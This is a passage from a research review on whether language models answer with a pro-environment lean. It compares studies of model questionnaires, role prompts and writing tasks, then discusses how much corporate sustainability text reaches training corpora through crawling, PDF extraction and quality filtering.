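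In the market role, the models agreed much more than in the other three roles that ethics is the most important thing for a company. This is hard to explain, because only the hierarchy prompt mentions ethics, so agreement should have been highest there. Ontrup and colleagues suggest that in a competitive company the models treat ethical behaviour as a means to success. That is possible, but nothing in the statement is about ethics as a means. Alpha for this part of the questionnaire was −0.08 in the market role, which means that responses to the related statements did not follow the same pattern, so the response to a single statement is weak evidence.

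The experiment also lacks a role prompt for an employee of a company with no particular culture, so we can't tell how much of the change from the default ratings came from the employee role and how much from the culture.

### AI and sustainability

The earlier study by Bush and colleagues, first released in May 2025, used the same models except for Mistral Large in place of the much smaller Mistral 7B. It mainly examined how AI and sustainability affect each other. The researchers compared the models with 105 people recruited through social media, who are unlikely to represent the public.

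One questionnaire concerned the effect of AI over the next ten years on each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), the models' averages ran from 4.16 for Mistral to 5.01 for LLaMA. The human average was 4.57, so people and models were about equally optimistic.

Another questionnaire had eight statements that AI and sustainability support each other and five that they conflict. GPT-4o's average ratings were 2.86 and 3.60 out of 6, and it was the only model to rate the statements about conflict higher. LLaMA was at the other extreme, with 5.52 and 2.70. The human respondents averaged 4.26 and 4.03, so they agreed slightly with both.

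These answers are weak evidence of how strongly a model favours protecting the environment. Someone who cares deeply about the climate might well agree that AI will hinder sustainable development, because of the electricity it uses. GPT-4o's scepticism about AI is therefore compatible with its high ratings for green supply chains.

These results bear on agreement bias because this questionnaire has statements on both sides. LLaMA, the model with the clearest signs of the bias on business ethics, disagreed on the whole with the statements about conflict. So it does not agree with everything, and its rating for the stockholder statement needs further explanation. Perhaps it treated the statement as a description of how companies behave. Yet when the researchers asked which of five kinds of institution were responsible for aligning AI with sustainable development, and allowed several answers,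 LLaMA and GPT-4o chose all five in every run. Among the people surveyed, between 52% and 77% chose each institution. The tendency to agree seems to depend on the format and subject of the question, so finding no bias on one questionnaire doesn't rule it out on another.

The models' answers favored sustainability much less strongly when the question set it against something else. Bush and colleagues asked whether the shift to AI or the shift to sustainability was more important, on a scale from 1 (AI) to 6 (sustainability), with a midpoint of 3.5. They write that all the models rated sustainability as more important, but LLaMA (3.41) and Mistral (3.37) averaged slightly on the AI side. GPT-4o averaged 3.62 and Claude 3.74, and only DeepSeek, at 3.91, was clearly above the midpoint.

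The answers also varied far more than usual. GPT-4o's standard deviation was 1.76 on a six-point scale, so its answers must often have favoured AI in one run and sustainability in the next. In Ceron and colleagues' terms, that is hardly a stance. Environmental spending in a company does not usually compete with AI, and the result might be different if the alternative were profit. But it suggests that a model's answers can strongly support sustainability without giving it priority.

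### Dividing a million

Bush and colleagues included one task closer to real work. They told each model to act as a decision-maker in an organisation and divide a budget of one million between a green supply chain initiative and an initiative to use AI in advertising. The model had to reply with only two numbers. The table shows the average over 100 runs, next to the answers about which shift was more important.

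| Model | Green supply chain | AI in advertising | Importance (1 = AI, 6 = sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 727,500 | 272,500 | 3.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 623,500 | 376,500 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4o | 600,500 | 399,500 | 3.62 |
| Mistral Large | 599,000 | 401,000 | 3.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 541,000 | 459,000 | 3.91 |

All five models gave more than half of the budget to the green supply chain. The researchers conclude that the patterns in the questionnaires carry over to practical decisions. Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did lean towards sustainability in both the budget and the questionnaire about importance, but that questionnaire did not predict the amounts. DeepSeek put the most weight on sustainability in the questionnaire but gave it the least money, while LLaMA leaned slightly towards AI but spent almost three-quarters of the budget on the green supply chain.

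The choice of alternative makes the task hard to interpret. Giving 600,000 to the green project could reflect a preference for the environment, but it could also reflect a view that supply chains are more essential to a company than advertising, or doubts about using AI in advertisements. The green project also came first in the required answer, and some models may give more to whichever option comes first. Bush and colleagues report no human results for this task, so it is unclear whether 600,000 is high.

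A better version would add a third project with no environmental purpose, such as a conventional warehouse upgrade, state the same cost and expected return for all three, and vary their order. The models would then divide the budget between two projects at a time. If a model gave 600,000 to the green project and 400,000 to AI in advertising, but also gave the warehouse upgrade 600,000 when it was paired with advertising, the first split would reflect a low rating of the advertising project. A preference for the environment should appear as a larger share for the green project when it is paired with the warehouse upgrade.

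## Does the lean hold against human surveys, in assigned roles and in written work?

Ontrup and colleagues had no human scores to compare with the models' ratings of green cooperation, because they had reworded the statements. A survey that Germany's environment ministry and environment agency run every two years partly fills that gap. In 2024, a representative sample of 2,552 adults answered its questions about their environmental attitudes. *Greener Than Humans?* tested 31 models from the United States, Europe and China on questions from that survey, in German.

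### Thirty-one models and 2,552 Germans

The main comparison uses 17 statements that have been in the survey since 2018. Seven are mostly about feelings, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. The other ten are about how people think, for example whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Each group gives a score from 0 to 10, and greener answers score higher.

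Nineteen models scored above the average German on both feelings and thinking, and four scored below on both. The other eight had mixed results.

Of the 31 models, 22 fell within one standard deviation of the German average. The researchers equate this range with 68% of the population. That is right for one normally distributed score, but with two scores, an ellipse drawn one standard deviation from the average covers only about 39% of people. Those models were therefore probably closer to the average German than most Germans are. A typical model answered like a fairly green member of the public, which is less striking than the near-perfect ratings that GPT-4o and Claude gave to green cooperation.

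The German statements can also be used to check for agreement bias. Five of the 17 go against environmentalism, including "Many things about the consequences of climate change are greatly exaggerated". If the scoring reverses these five, as is usual, a model that fully agreed with every statement would score 7.1 on feelings and 7.0 on thinking. The models' scores ranged from about 6 to 10, so agreement bias could explain scores near 7 but not the highest ones.

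Some of the statements are closer to facts than to values, such as the one that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany. The researchers also told the models to judge each statement by the best information available to them. A model could therefore outscore the public partly by following climate science more closely. Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored particularly high on thinking but rather low on feelings. Perhaps their developers trained them not to claim emotions, in which case they might reject "It worries me" while accepting the reason for the worry.

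The researchers found no clear link between a model's score and its size, release date or country of origin. Both Grok models had scores among the six lowest. Scores also varied somewhat among the Sauerkraut models, which developers made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama in different ways. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning caused these differences, since the underlying model was similar.

They left out eight other models. Five failed simple factual questions, such as whether Paris is in Spain. The other three, including a version of Mistral 7B, gave answers that depended on the order of the options. Ontrup and colleagues also used Mistral 7B, so its ratings in their study deserve some caution.

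### When a model may decline to answer

The German comparison, like the study by Ontrup and colleagues, required an answer to every question. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the option "Refused" on every question, in a survey covering 20 subjects with 12 to 38 questions each. The models still took a strong and consistent side on environmentalism, among other subjects, so this lean does not depend on forcing them to choose.

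One of the ten models was LLaMA 3.3 70B, which in Ontrup and colleagues' study gave high ratings both to putting ethics first and to the claim that nothing matters if stockholders are unhappy. Its answers were the most extreme of the ten, averaging 0.79 on a scale from 0 (always neutral) to 1 (always extreme). They were also the least consistent across questions on the same subject, even though the model almost always gave the same answer when Kour and colleagues repeated a question. Its conflicting ratings on business ethics therefore look like part of a general tendency to choose extreme answers.

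Asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably make them more neutral. It lowered LLaMA's extremeness score to 0.69 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.64.

Kour and colleagues also conclude that newer models are less neutral and less consistent than older ones from the same developer, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.51 to 0.65 between versions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored almost the same when they answered directly (0.43 and 0.45), and GPT-4o was slightly more consistent. The two LLaMA models differ too much in size (3 billion and 70 billion parameters) for their scores to show much about the effect of age.

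### What a tonne of carbon should cost

None of the statements about green cooperation mentioned a cost. For the German comparison, the researchers added their own questions about money. They asked each model how many euros it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and how much economic damage that tonne causes.

Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros per tonne. The German environment agency estimated the damage from a tonne of emissions at 300 euros for 2024, while companies paid an average of 73.43 euros per tonne for European Union emission permits at auction in 2025. Eleven models gave prices of up to 100 euros, roughly in line with permit prices. By the agency's estimate, most models' prices would charge polluters less than the full cost of the damage. Many models also gave a price below their own estimate of the damage.

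The researchers warn against reading too much into these answers. A model's valuation of ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. The answers about money also correlated only weakly with the other scores, so a model's agreement with green statements was a poor guide to the price it would put on pollution.

A model's advice on daily life was easier to predict. The researchers asked how much meat a person should eat, how far they should drive and how many flights they should take, then estimated how much the advice would cut emissions. The top models, from the Gemini, Qwen and GPT families, recommended changes that would save about four to five tonnes a year. The lowest figure was under one tonne, and both Grok models were in the bottom third. Models with greener thinking generally recommended larger cuts, although DeepSeek-Chat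 scored high for thinking and gave fairly modest advice.

### Giving up returns

In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) asked directly about a trade-off between profit and ESG, the environmental, social and governance matters that companies report on. They took questions from two earlier surveys, one of professional fund managers around the world and one of private investors in the United States. They told ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, to answer as a member of each group at the time of the original survey.

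| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *Fund managers* | | |
| Importance of environmental and social performance to a company's value (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Importance of greenhouse gas emissions (0 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| Expected share performance of companies with a good record (−2 to 2) | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Expected share performance of companies with a poor record (−2 to 2) | −0.70 | −1.22 |
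| *Private investors* | | |
| Expected annual return on ESG shares | 5.20% | 6.60% |
| Expected annual return on the whole market | 7.13% | 6.80% |

A higher forecast for green companies is a factual belief that a model could hold without caring about the environment, so the answers about giving up returns are better evidence of a value. A third of the fund managers would not accept any loss of long-term return for better environmental and social performance, but none of the models chose that option. Of the models' answers, 47% accepted a loss of 1 to 10 basis points a year, and 17% accepted 11 to 50, a range that only 9% of fund managers accepted.

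A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a loss of 10 basis points on a million-euro investment is 1,000 euros a year. The models were willing to give up some return for environmental and social improvements, but often not much. When they ranked six influences on a company's value, they put environmental and social performance fifth on average, while the fund managers had put it last. Li and Yu describe the models' ranking as much closer to the core of a company's value, which overstates a difference of one place.

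In the role of private investors, the models gave "It's the right thing to do" as the main reason for buying ESG shares in 61% of their answers. Among real investors, 48% gave no specific reason. Every model also rated itself "very" or "extremely" concerned about climate change, while the real investors' levels of concern varied widely.

Li and Yu stress how uniform the models' views were, but some of that uniformity comes from their use of settings that limit randomness. The similarity between models from different companies is more informative, although they tested only ten models.

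### "You are" and "I am"

The models in Li and Yu's study gave greener answers than real fund managers, even when told to answer as one. But an assigned role can still move a model's answers far from its default. The German comparison tested this on Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using six occupations. One prompt assigned the role of chief financial officer ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"). Others described an employee of a campaign group for social and environmental justice, an economically liberal politician or the founder of a technology company.

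All three models scored higher on both feelings and thinking when playing a campaigner than by default, and tended to score lower when playing a liberal politician. Their answers as a finance director were closer to the default but often less green.

These prompts are more informative than the company-culture prompts that Ontrup and colleagues used, because the finance director prompt does not mention values. A model that answers differently in that role must already associate the job with certain views.

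The researchers then changed "You are" to "I am", so that the prompt described the user instead of the model. A user who mentions their job in passing may only want the model's usual answer, and a model that changes its answer to suit them is mirroring them.

The table shows how far the models moved from their default answers, averaged over the six occupations. The researchers measured this as the straight-line distance on a graph with feelings on one axis and thinking on the other. For example, if a role lowered one score by 1.2 points and the other by 1.6, the distance would be 2.

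| Model | "You are" | "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.2 changed least in both cases. Claude changed more when the user had the job than when the model did. These shifts are large, given that the default scores of all 31 models fell within a range of about four points.

The "I am" figures may overstate mirroring, because many of the survey statements are in the first person. After reading "I am the CFO of a large corporation" and then a statement that begins "It worries me", a model could reasonably take "me" to mean the CFO. It would then be estimating the CFO's answer without changing its own view. The researchers counted such shifts as accuracy in another test, where they used "I am" prompts to describe five types of German, from committed environmentalists to opponents of climate policy, and checked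 how well the models reproduced each type's real scores. A question whose answer should not depend on who is asking, such as how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, would be a better test of mirroring.

The models were not very accurate either. They missed the real scores by an average of 1.95 to 2.29 points, even though the prompts stated the attitudes outright. One prompt included the statement "I find the fear many people have of climate change exaggerated".

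A model's answers about the environment therefore vary with who seems to be speaking or listening, though its default answers are usually greener than the average person's. The same assistant might give a finance director and a campaigner different advice about the same supplier.

The answers models gave as a finance director are weak evidence against the business-writing explanation. Finance directors help to produce annual reports, so a model that had learned its green views mainly from company text might be expected to keep them in that role, but the answers often became less green. The evidence is weak because the survey includes statements in favour of lower living standards and limits to growth, which few companies would endorse in a report.

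### From short answers to long ones

People usually ask an assistant for a report, a speech or advice, and rarely ask it to rate a statement from 1 to 7. A model's ratings may be a poor guide to what it writes.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five small open models. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. One dilemma is whether to reveal a health condition, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. They inferred each model's ranking of 301 values from the actions it chose in its short answers. They then asked each model for longer answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its strongest values, and inferred a second ranking from that order.

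The two rankings were only weakly correlated. The correlation was modestly stronger after post-training than in the base models. Rankings from long answers of different lengths also did not always match, and they matched worst when one of the answers had only five arguments.

The models' values may not have changed with the length of the answer, since Nair and Wang inferred values differently for each format, and a model may put an argument first because it is easy to explain. Still, if the order of a model's arguments depends this much on how many it must give, its rating on a seven-point scale is unlikely to predict much about what it will emphasize in a ten-page report. The environment could be an exception, since models take a more consistent side on it than on many other subjects.

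### Blogs, essays and song lyrics

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested which side models take when asked to write about political subjects. They drew 212 subjects and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, and kept the users' spelling mistakes. They combined every subject with 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each request from each of eight models, which gave 5,000 texts per model on each subject. None of the requests told the model to take a side. Llama 3.1 70B then classed each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". It often confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never confused support with opposition.

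GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, had only 12 subjects on which most of its texts were entirely positive. "Environmental sustainability" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" were among the five most one-sidedly positive. The lean in the questionnaires therefore also appears in written work, at least for this model.

The wording of the subjects probably exaggerated the lean. The subjects on which GPT-4o-mini was most neutral included "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", phrases that invite a discussion of both sides. Those it wrote about positively included "helping the homeless" and the two on the environment, which name goals that few people oppose outright. Someone who asks for a blog about environmental sustainability probably expects a favourable one. A subject such as "the cost of carbon taxes to manufacturers" might have produced far more balanced texts.

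Röttger and colleagues also asked for one-sided texts, for example about a subject "being bad". GPT-4o-mini wrote negatively on 197 of the 212 subjects when asked, but on 86 of them its usual response also briefly mentioned the other side without being asked to. The more often it wrote only positive texts about a subject by default, the less often it wrote only negative ones on request (correlation −0.65). A manager who asks for the case against a green investment may therefore get a softer argument than one who asks for the case for it.

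The eight models took very similar stances. On a scale from 0 (two models took each stance equally often) to 1 (their stances never overlapped), no pair averaged more than about 0.02. Two were Olmo 2 models, whose training text is public, so researchers trying to explain the slant of a closed model like GPT-4o-mini could begin with Olmo's training data. But as the comparisons between corpora showed, researchers cannot tell from a close match which text a model learned from. Röttger and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause, but suggest that a general instruction to models to "encourage fairness and kindness" could lead to progressive positions on some subjects.

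They ran these tests in November 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, repeated the method in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They tested six newer systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. They used 107 policy proposals from Swedish voting guides, such as a tax on aviation, instead of broad subjects. This largely avoids the wording problem, because a proposed tax has obvious opponents.

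The study collected 148,302 texts using 77 templates and three framings of each proposal (neutral, positive and negative). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, while ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or balanced text. That fits OpenAI's rule about objectivity on contested questions, though the study was not designed to test whether the rule is the cause. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

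All six systems were closer to the Social Democrats than to any other party, including the Greens. But the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant once Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model has a clear overall preference and that the slant depends on the issue and the task. Models can therefore be one-sided about sustainability as a goal and still more balanced about particular policies. The Swedish study is the closest thing to a repeat on current models, but it also predates the newest releases of late 2026.

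### Cautious solutions

A text can favour the environment and still be cautious about what should change. Hamish van der Ven, who researches sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, describes an example in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*. He and several students asked four chatbots the same questions about the causes and consequences of nine environmental problems and how to solve them. The chatbots mostly proposed gradual measures, such as cleaner technology and public education, and avoided radical ones, such as giving up on endless economic growth.

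They also blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations. Investors in particular escaped blame, according to the summary of the study in *Greener Than Humans?*.

Whether this amounts to bias depends on what a good answer should contain. Van der Ven thinks gradual measures are too slow to prevent environmental crises, but someone who disagrees could see the same answers as realistic. The objection to public education rests more on evidence. In Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, van der Ven is surprised by how often chatbots recommend it, given research suggesting it does not work. The article also reports that updated chatbots were as biased as the older ones, but it dates from early 2025, so the updated versions are now old too.

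These findings help to explain the high ratings for green cooperation. Joint planning with suppliers is a gradual, voluntary measure that doesn't involve blaming anyone. A model could rate it 7 out of 7 and still never suggest stricter laws or criticise investors. Ontrup and colleagues' questionnaire included no more demanding measures, so it could not distinguish a model whose answers favour voluntary cooperation from one whose answers favour government compulsion.

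We would also expect this kind of caution from a model trained on what companies write about the environment, since companies have little reason to blame themselves or their investors. But the caution could also come from government leaflets and school materials, which recommend awareness and new technology too, or from post-training, which could teach a model to avoid controversial proposals. Researchers could compare these explanations by having a base model and its post-trained version continue a neutral article about the causes of an environmental problem, and counting how often the continuations name companies as a cause.

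### Press releases and analysts' reports

Companies already use models to write for the public. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of text that models wrote or substantially changed in 537,413 company press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. Their method estimates this share across a large collection and does not identify individual releases.

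On Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, the share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which generally serves larger companies, it levelled off at about 16%. The method flagged 2% to 3% of the text even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the true figures could be a little lower. They could also be higher, because text from newer models may be harder to detect, which Liang and colleagues give as one possible reason why growth seemed to stop. Their data is more than two years old, so it does not show the current share.

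Liang and colleagues did not examine what the press releases said about the environment or how positive they were. The slant that Röttger and colleagues measured may not appear in press releases, because a company that asks for one supplies its own facts and message. If the slant does appear, it will be in a great deal of business writing, some of which may later become training text.

Li and Yu looked for such an effect among financial analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. They checked more than 36,000 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 with a program that detects AI-written text, to find out when each analyst began using a model. The reports with AI-written text focused more on ESG. After analysts started using AI, they also became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores, and more optimistic about those companies than other analysts were. They became slightly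 less optimistic about companies with low scores, so AI had not simply made them more optimistic about all companies.

This fits with analysts picking up the models' views, but analysts choose when to start using AI. Some may have begun when they moved to a job with more work on sustainability, or when their employer introduced both AI tools and new ESG guidelines. In a stronger test, researchers would give all the analysts the same company data and let a randomly chosen group use a model.

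Greenwashing, which means presenting a company as greener than it is, needs a different test, one that compares the text with the facts. A positive tone is not proof, since a company that has halved its emissions has good reason to sound positive. Researchers could give a model figures for an invented company whose emissions fell by 3% while its sales fell by 10%, so that it now emits more per euro of sales, and ask for a paragraph for the annual report. A misleading paragraph would present the 3% fall as an achievement and leave out the drop in sales and the rise in emissions per euro. Repeating the request with equally mixed figures on workplace accidents would show whether the model favours the company on every subject or especially on the environment.

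## How much sustainability language do companies publish, and how much reaches training data?

Székely and vom Brocke (2017), in *What can we learn from corporate sustainability reporting?*, sorted 9,514 sustainability reports from 1999 to 2015 into 42 topics. Companies have disclosed much more since then, but a report can affect a model only if its text is included in the training data, and it can be excluded at several stages.

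### Ten years of European reports

A team from LMU Munich and the University of Cologne measured the recent growth in a 2026 *Nature Communications* study. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Sustainability reports*, the team examined the annual and sustainability reports of Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 2014 to 2023. The roughly 9,000 PDFs contained 1.7 million pages, or about 190 pages per document and 280 pages per company per year.

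The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to search the reports for 501 environmental, social and governance indicators. The average number of indicators that companies disclosed rose by 52.4% over the period, or just under 5% a year. The amount of prose may have grown at a different rate, because many indicators are numbers and a single table can hold dozens of them.

In 2014, companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth of companies, but by 2023 they disclosed only 6.8% fewer. These figures show only that the gap in disclosure narrowed, although the release describes sustainability performance and transparency as "converging". The amount a company published about sustainability had become a poor guide to its performance.

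Companies reported less consistently on environmental effects along the value chain, which includes suppliers. Ontrup and colleagues' green questionnaire covers a similar subject, so disclosure grew less on the topic that matters most to their explanation.

Some of the growth came from legal requirements. The European Union's Non-Financial Reporting Directive required public-interest companies with more than 500 employees to report on matters such as the environment. The EU then passed a stricter directive that would have raised the number of companies covered from roughly 12,000 to 50,000, but it has since narrowed that directive's scope.

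### Fewer mentions of climate in the United States

Large American companies also report on sustainability, but they seem to have become more careful about the words they use. Trellis' *How the anti-ESG movement is reshaping corporate sustainability reports*, a 2025 opinion article, says that 90% of S&P 500 companies publish detailed ESG disclosures. It also cites research by AlphaSense, a market intelligence company, which found that mentions of climate change at US companies had fallen by 30% and mentions of diversity, equity and inclusion by nearly 70%.

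The article attributes the change to a political backlash against ESG. In March 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rules in court. Some companies have responded by "green-hushing", or continuing environmental work while saying less about it. According to Trellis, sustainability reports themselves have not shrunk and may have become more detailed.

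These counts are second-hand, and the article does not give the years or the kinds of document that AlphaSense compared. The kind of document could matter a lot, because a chief executive can leave climate change out of a call with investors while the company's sustainability report stays as long as before. The figures are therefore better evidence that companies changed their vocabulary than that they published less.

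Even a real fall would take years to change a typical corpus, because developers train on text from many years at once. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, combined 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into one corpus. Suppose companies' writing about climate grew steadily from 100 units in the first year to 152 in the tenth, for a total of 1,260. If they wrote 30% less in the eleventh year, they would add 106 units instead of 152, and the total would be only 3% smaller than without the fall. The five models that Ontrup and colleagues tested had all come out by early 2025, so they probably learned mostly from text written before the retreat.

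### Growth, commitment and customers

A model trained on company reports would also learn how companies usually argue for sustainability. *The Evolution of Biodiversity in Corporate Discourse* (2025) examined 2,139 sustainability reports published between 2014 and 2023 by powerful companies in farming and food, construction, and mining. It used language models, with checks by human coders, to classify the reasons companies gave for valuing nature.

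Companies gave mostly economic reasons. A mining company might say that restoring a wetland will prevent costly delays, without mentioning any value the wetland has for its own sake. Other reasons became somewhat more common over the decade, most of all in mining. Food companies used more ecological arguments, while construction companies continued to use almost only economic ones.

Reports have also tended to be general. Around 2020, the Alliance for Corporate Transparency analysed what 1,000 European companies disclosed under the EU's earlier directive. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Reporting on human rights & sustainability remains 'troublingly poor'*, the companies concentrated on policies and commitments, and most gave no specific information about targets, results, risks or impacts.

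The chief executives' letters that open these reports show the style in a concentrated form. *Institutional differences in CEO sustainability messages* (Yoon, 2026) compares letters from 343 reports by Korean companies with letters from 323 reports by large companies elsewhere, all in English and from 2013 to 2019. Yoon scored the 20 most frequent words in each group by centrality, which is high for words that often share sentences with other well-connected words.

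"Management", "growth" and "market" were more central in the Korean letters, while "community", "customer" and "commitment" were more central in the others. Yoon concludes that the Korean companies relied more on symbolic gestures and the others on substantive commitments. The wording of the letters can't establish that, because a company can use the word "commitment" without committing to anything.

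Part of the evidence is also weak. Yoon used a second method to find the words closest in meaning to "sustainability". These included "thank" and "gratitude" in the Korean letters, and "success" and "responsibility" in the non-Korean letters. But in the non-Korean letters, the closest word scored 0.9999 and the tenth closest 0.9998, on a scale where 1 means identical. With scores so close together, the order of the words means very little. The Korean result could come from letters that end by thanking readers for their support.

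Neither of the two lists of frequent words contains "supplier" or a word for a cost, a harm or a failure, and only the Korean list contains "environment". The letters could still cover all of these subjects in less frequent words, but they were mainly about business, people and plans.

Earlier studies that Yoon reviews had similar findings. One found that companies with weaker sustainability records used more positive language and emphasized future achievements more. Another found that chief executives often played down bad results in their letters or spread the blame for them. If such letters are typical, the company writing in a model's training data would contain many reasons why sustainability is good for business and few cases where a company had to choose between the two.

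### Getting a report out of a PDF

Companies put press releases and short statements about sustainability on ordinary web pages, but they usually publish full reports as PDFs. The format greatly affects what reaches training data. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes how the AI company built a corpus from PDFs, explains that earlier corpora came almost entirely from web pages. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, and their text is hard to extract because a PDF stores instructions for drawing a page, with no clear record of which words belong together.

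Common Crawl also truncates large files. Until March 2025 it kept only about the first megabyte of each file, and it now keeps about five. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, which other researchers had downloaded again in full where necessary. The old limit had truncated 23% of the PDFs, but those files held 63% of the text. PDFs of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the files and held 54% of the text.

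A PDF cut off this way is often useless. Many PDFs end with an index that software uses to find each page, so a file without its end may not open. Foppiano tried two common programs on the cut files. One failed to open 97% of them, and the other opened nearly all of them but got no text from 72%. Anyone who used these programs on the crawl alone therefore could not get between 55% and 62% of all the text in the PDFs. With the newer limit, the cut files would still hold about 30% of the text.

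Foppiano did not count company reports separately, but a 190-page report with photographs and charts could easily exceed the old limit. If a developer relied on the crawl alone, most full reports probably never reached the model. The company writing that reached it would have been mainly web pages, such as press releases and short accounts of company values.

Developers can recover some of the missing text by downloading the PDFs again. Hugging Face tried this with 303 million files and retrieved 162 million. Many links in older crawls no longer worked, so earlier reports are probably harder to recover than recent ones. The finished corpus has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. At least one developer has trained a model on part of it, the Italian documents (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Hugging Face started the project in 2025, too late for the five models in Ontrup and colleagues' study,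 but those models' developers may have collected PDFs themselves.

The 1.7 million pages from Europe's largest companies would come to roughly 0.9 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of a corpus of 3 trillion. This assumes about 540 tokens per page, the average in another PDF corpus that Foppiano mentions, which has 9.7 billion tokens on 18 million pages. If 50,000 companies each published 280 pages a year, they would add nearly 8 billion tokens a year, or 0.25% of the same corpus. That second estimate is generous, because smaller companies write shorter reports and many of the pages contain financial accounts. But the experiment with Chinese state media suggested that even a small share can matter if there is little other text on the same subject.

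### Which PDFs developers want

Some developers build their own PDF collections, but those who describe them were mostly looking for academic and professional knowledge. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a collection of tens of millions of PDFs that gives priority to science, medicine, social sciences, education, the humanities and law, but not to business. The *Olmo 3* collection was meant for academic papers and began with 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after several rounds of filtering.

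The developers of Olmo 3 removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Either rule might exclude an annual report filled with accounts, while a sustainability report that is mostly prose would be kept. The corpus would then keep companies' descriptions of their environmental work but lose many of the figures that could support or contradict them. It would also reflect less of the growth in disclosure that the European researchers measured, since much of that growth was in numbers.

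The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash split each PDF into pieces of about 4,096 tokens before scoring their quality. A 190-page report of about 100,000 tokens would become 25 pieces, so the filter could keep a well-written chapter on climate even if it removed the financial accounts. This weakens the earlier suggestion that environmental statements would have little effect because pages of financial and legal text surround them.

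### Duplicates, filters and mixtures

Ordinary web pages are easier to collect, but developers discard most of them as well. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) describe the main steps in *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide to building training sets. Developers remove duplicates, filter out low-quality text, and then decide how much of each kind of text to use.

Removing duplicates affects company text because much of it is repeated. A press release may appear on the company's site and on 50 news sites. If the copies are nearly identical, a developer will usually keep only one, so wide distribution alone does not give a company much more weight in training. Rewritten versions are more likely to be kept. A standard paragraph about the company's values is also more likely to be kept when it appears in many otherwise different documents, because Parmar and colleagues used methods that compare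 whole documents.

The quality filter has a larger effect. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. They used a large Llama model to label a sample of pages and trained a small model on those labels to classify the rest.

They also applied two widely used quality filters, each of which kept about 30 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for their educational value. The DCLM filter gives high scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of tokens in the categories most relevant to companies and the environment.

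| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Industry | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Organisations' news and announcements | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Organisations' "About" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
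| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Both filters reduced the share of finance and business text, and the DCLM filter also removed most of what organisations write about themselves. It cut announcements from about 6.8 billion tokens to about 180 million. News articles also fell, but by a smaller proportion, so the ratio of journalists' text to organisations' announcements rose from 2.6 to 1 to 6.5 to 1. The FineWeb-Edu filter hardly changed this ratio.

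Developers then choose the final mixture to suit their purpose. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of topics that scored best on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The mixture they found had 3.5% finance and business text, less than half the original share, and more than six times as much science and technology text as the original. By contrast, *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that YuanLab.ai, which was developing a model for companies, increased the share of text about finance, law and manufacturing and reduced advertising and low-value news.

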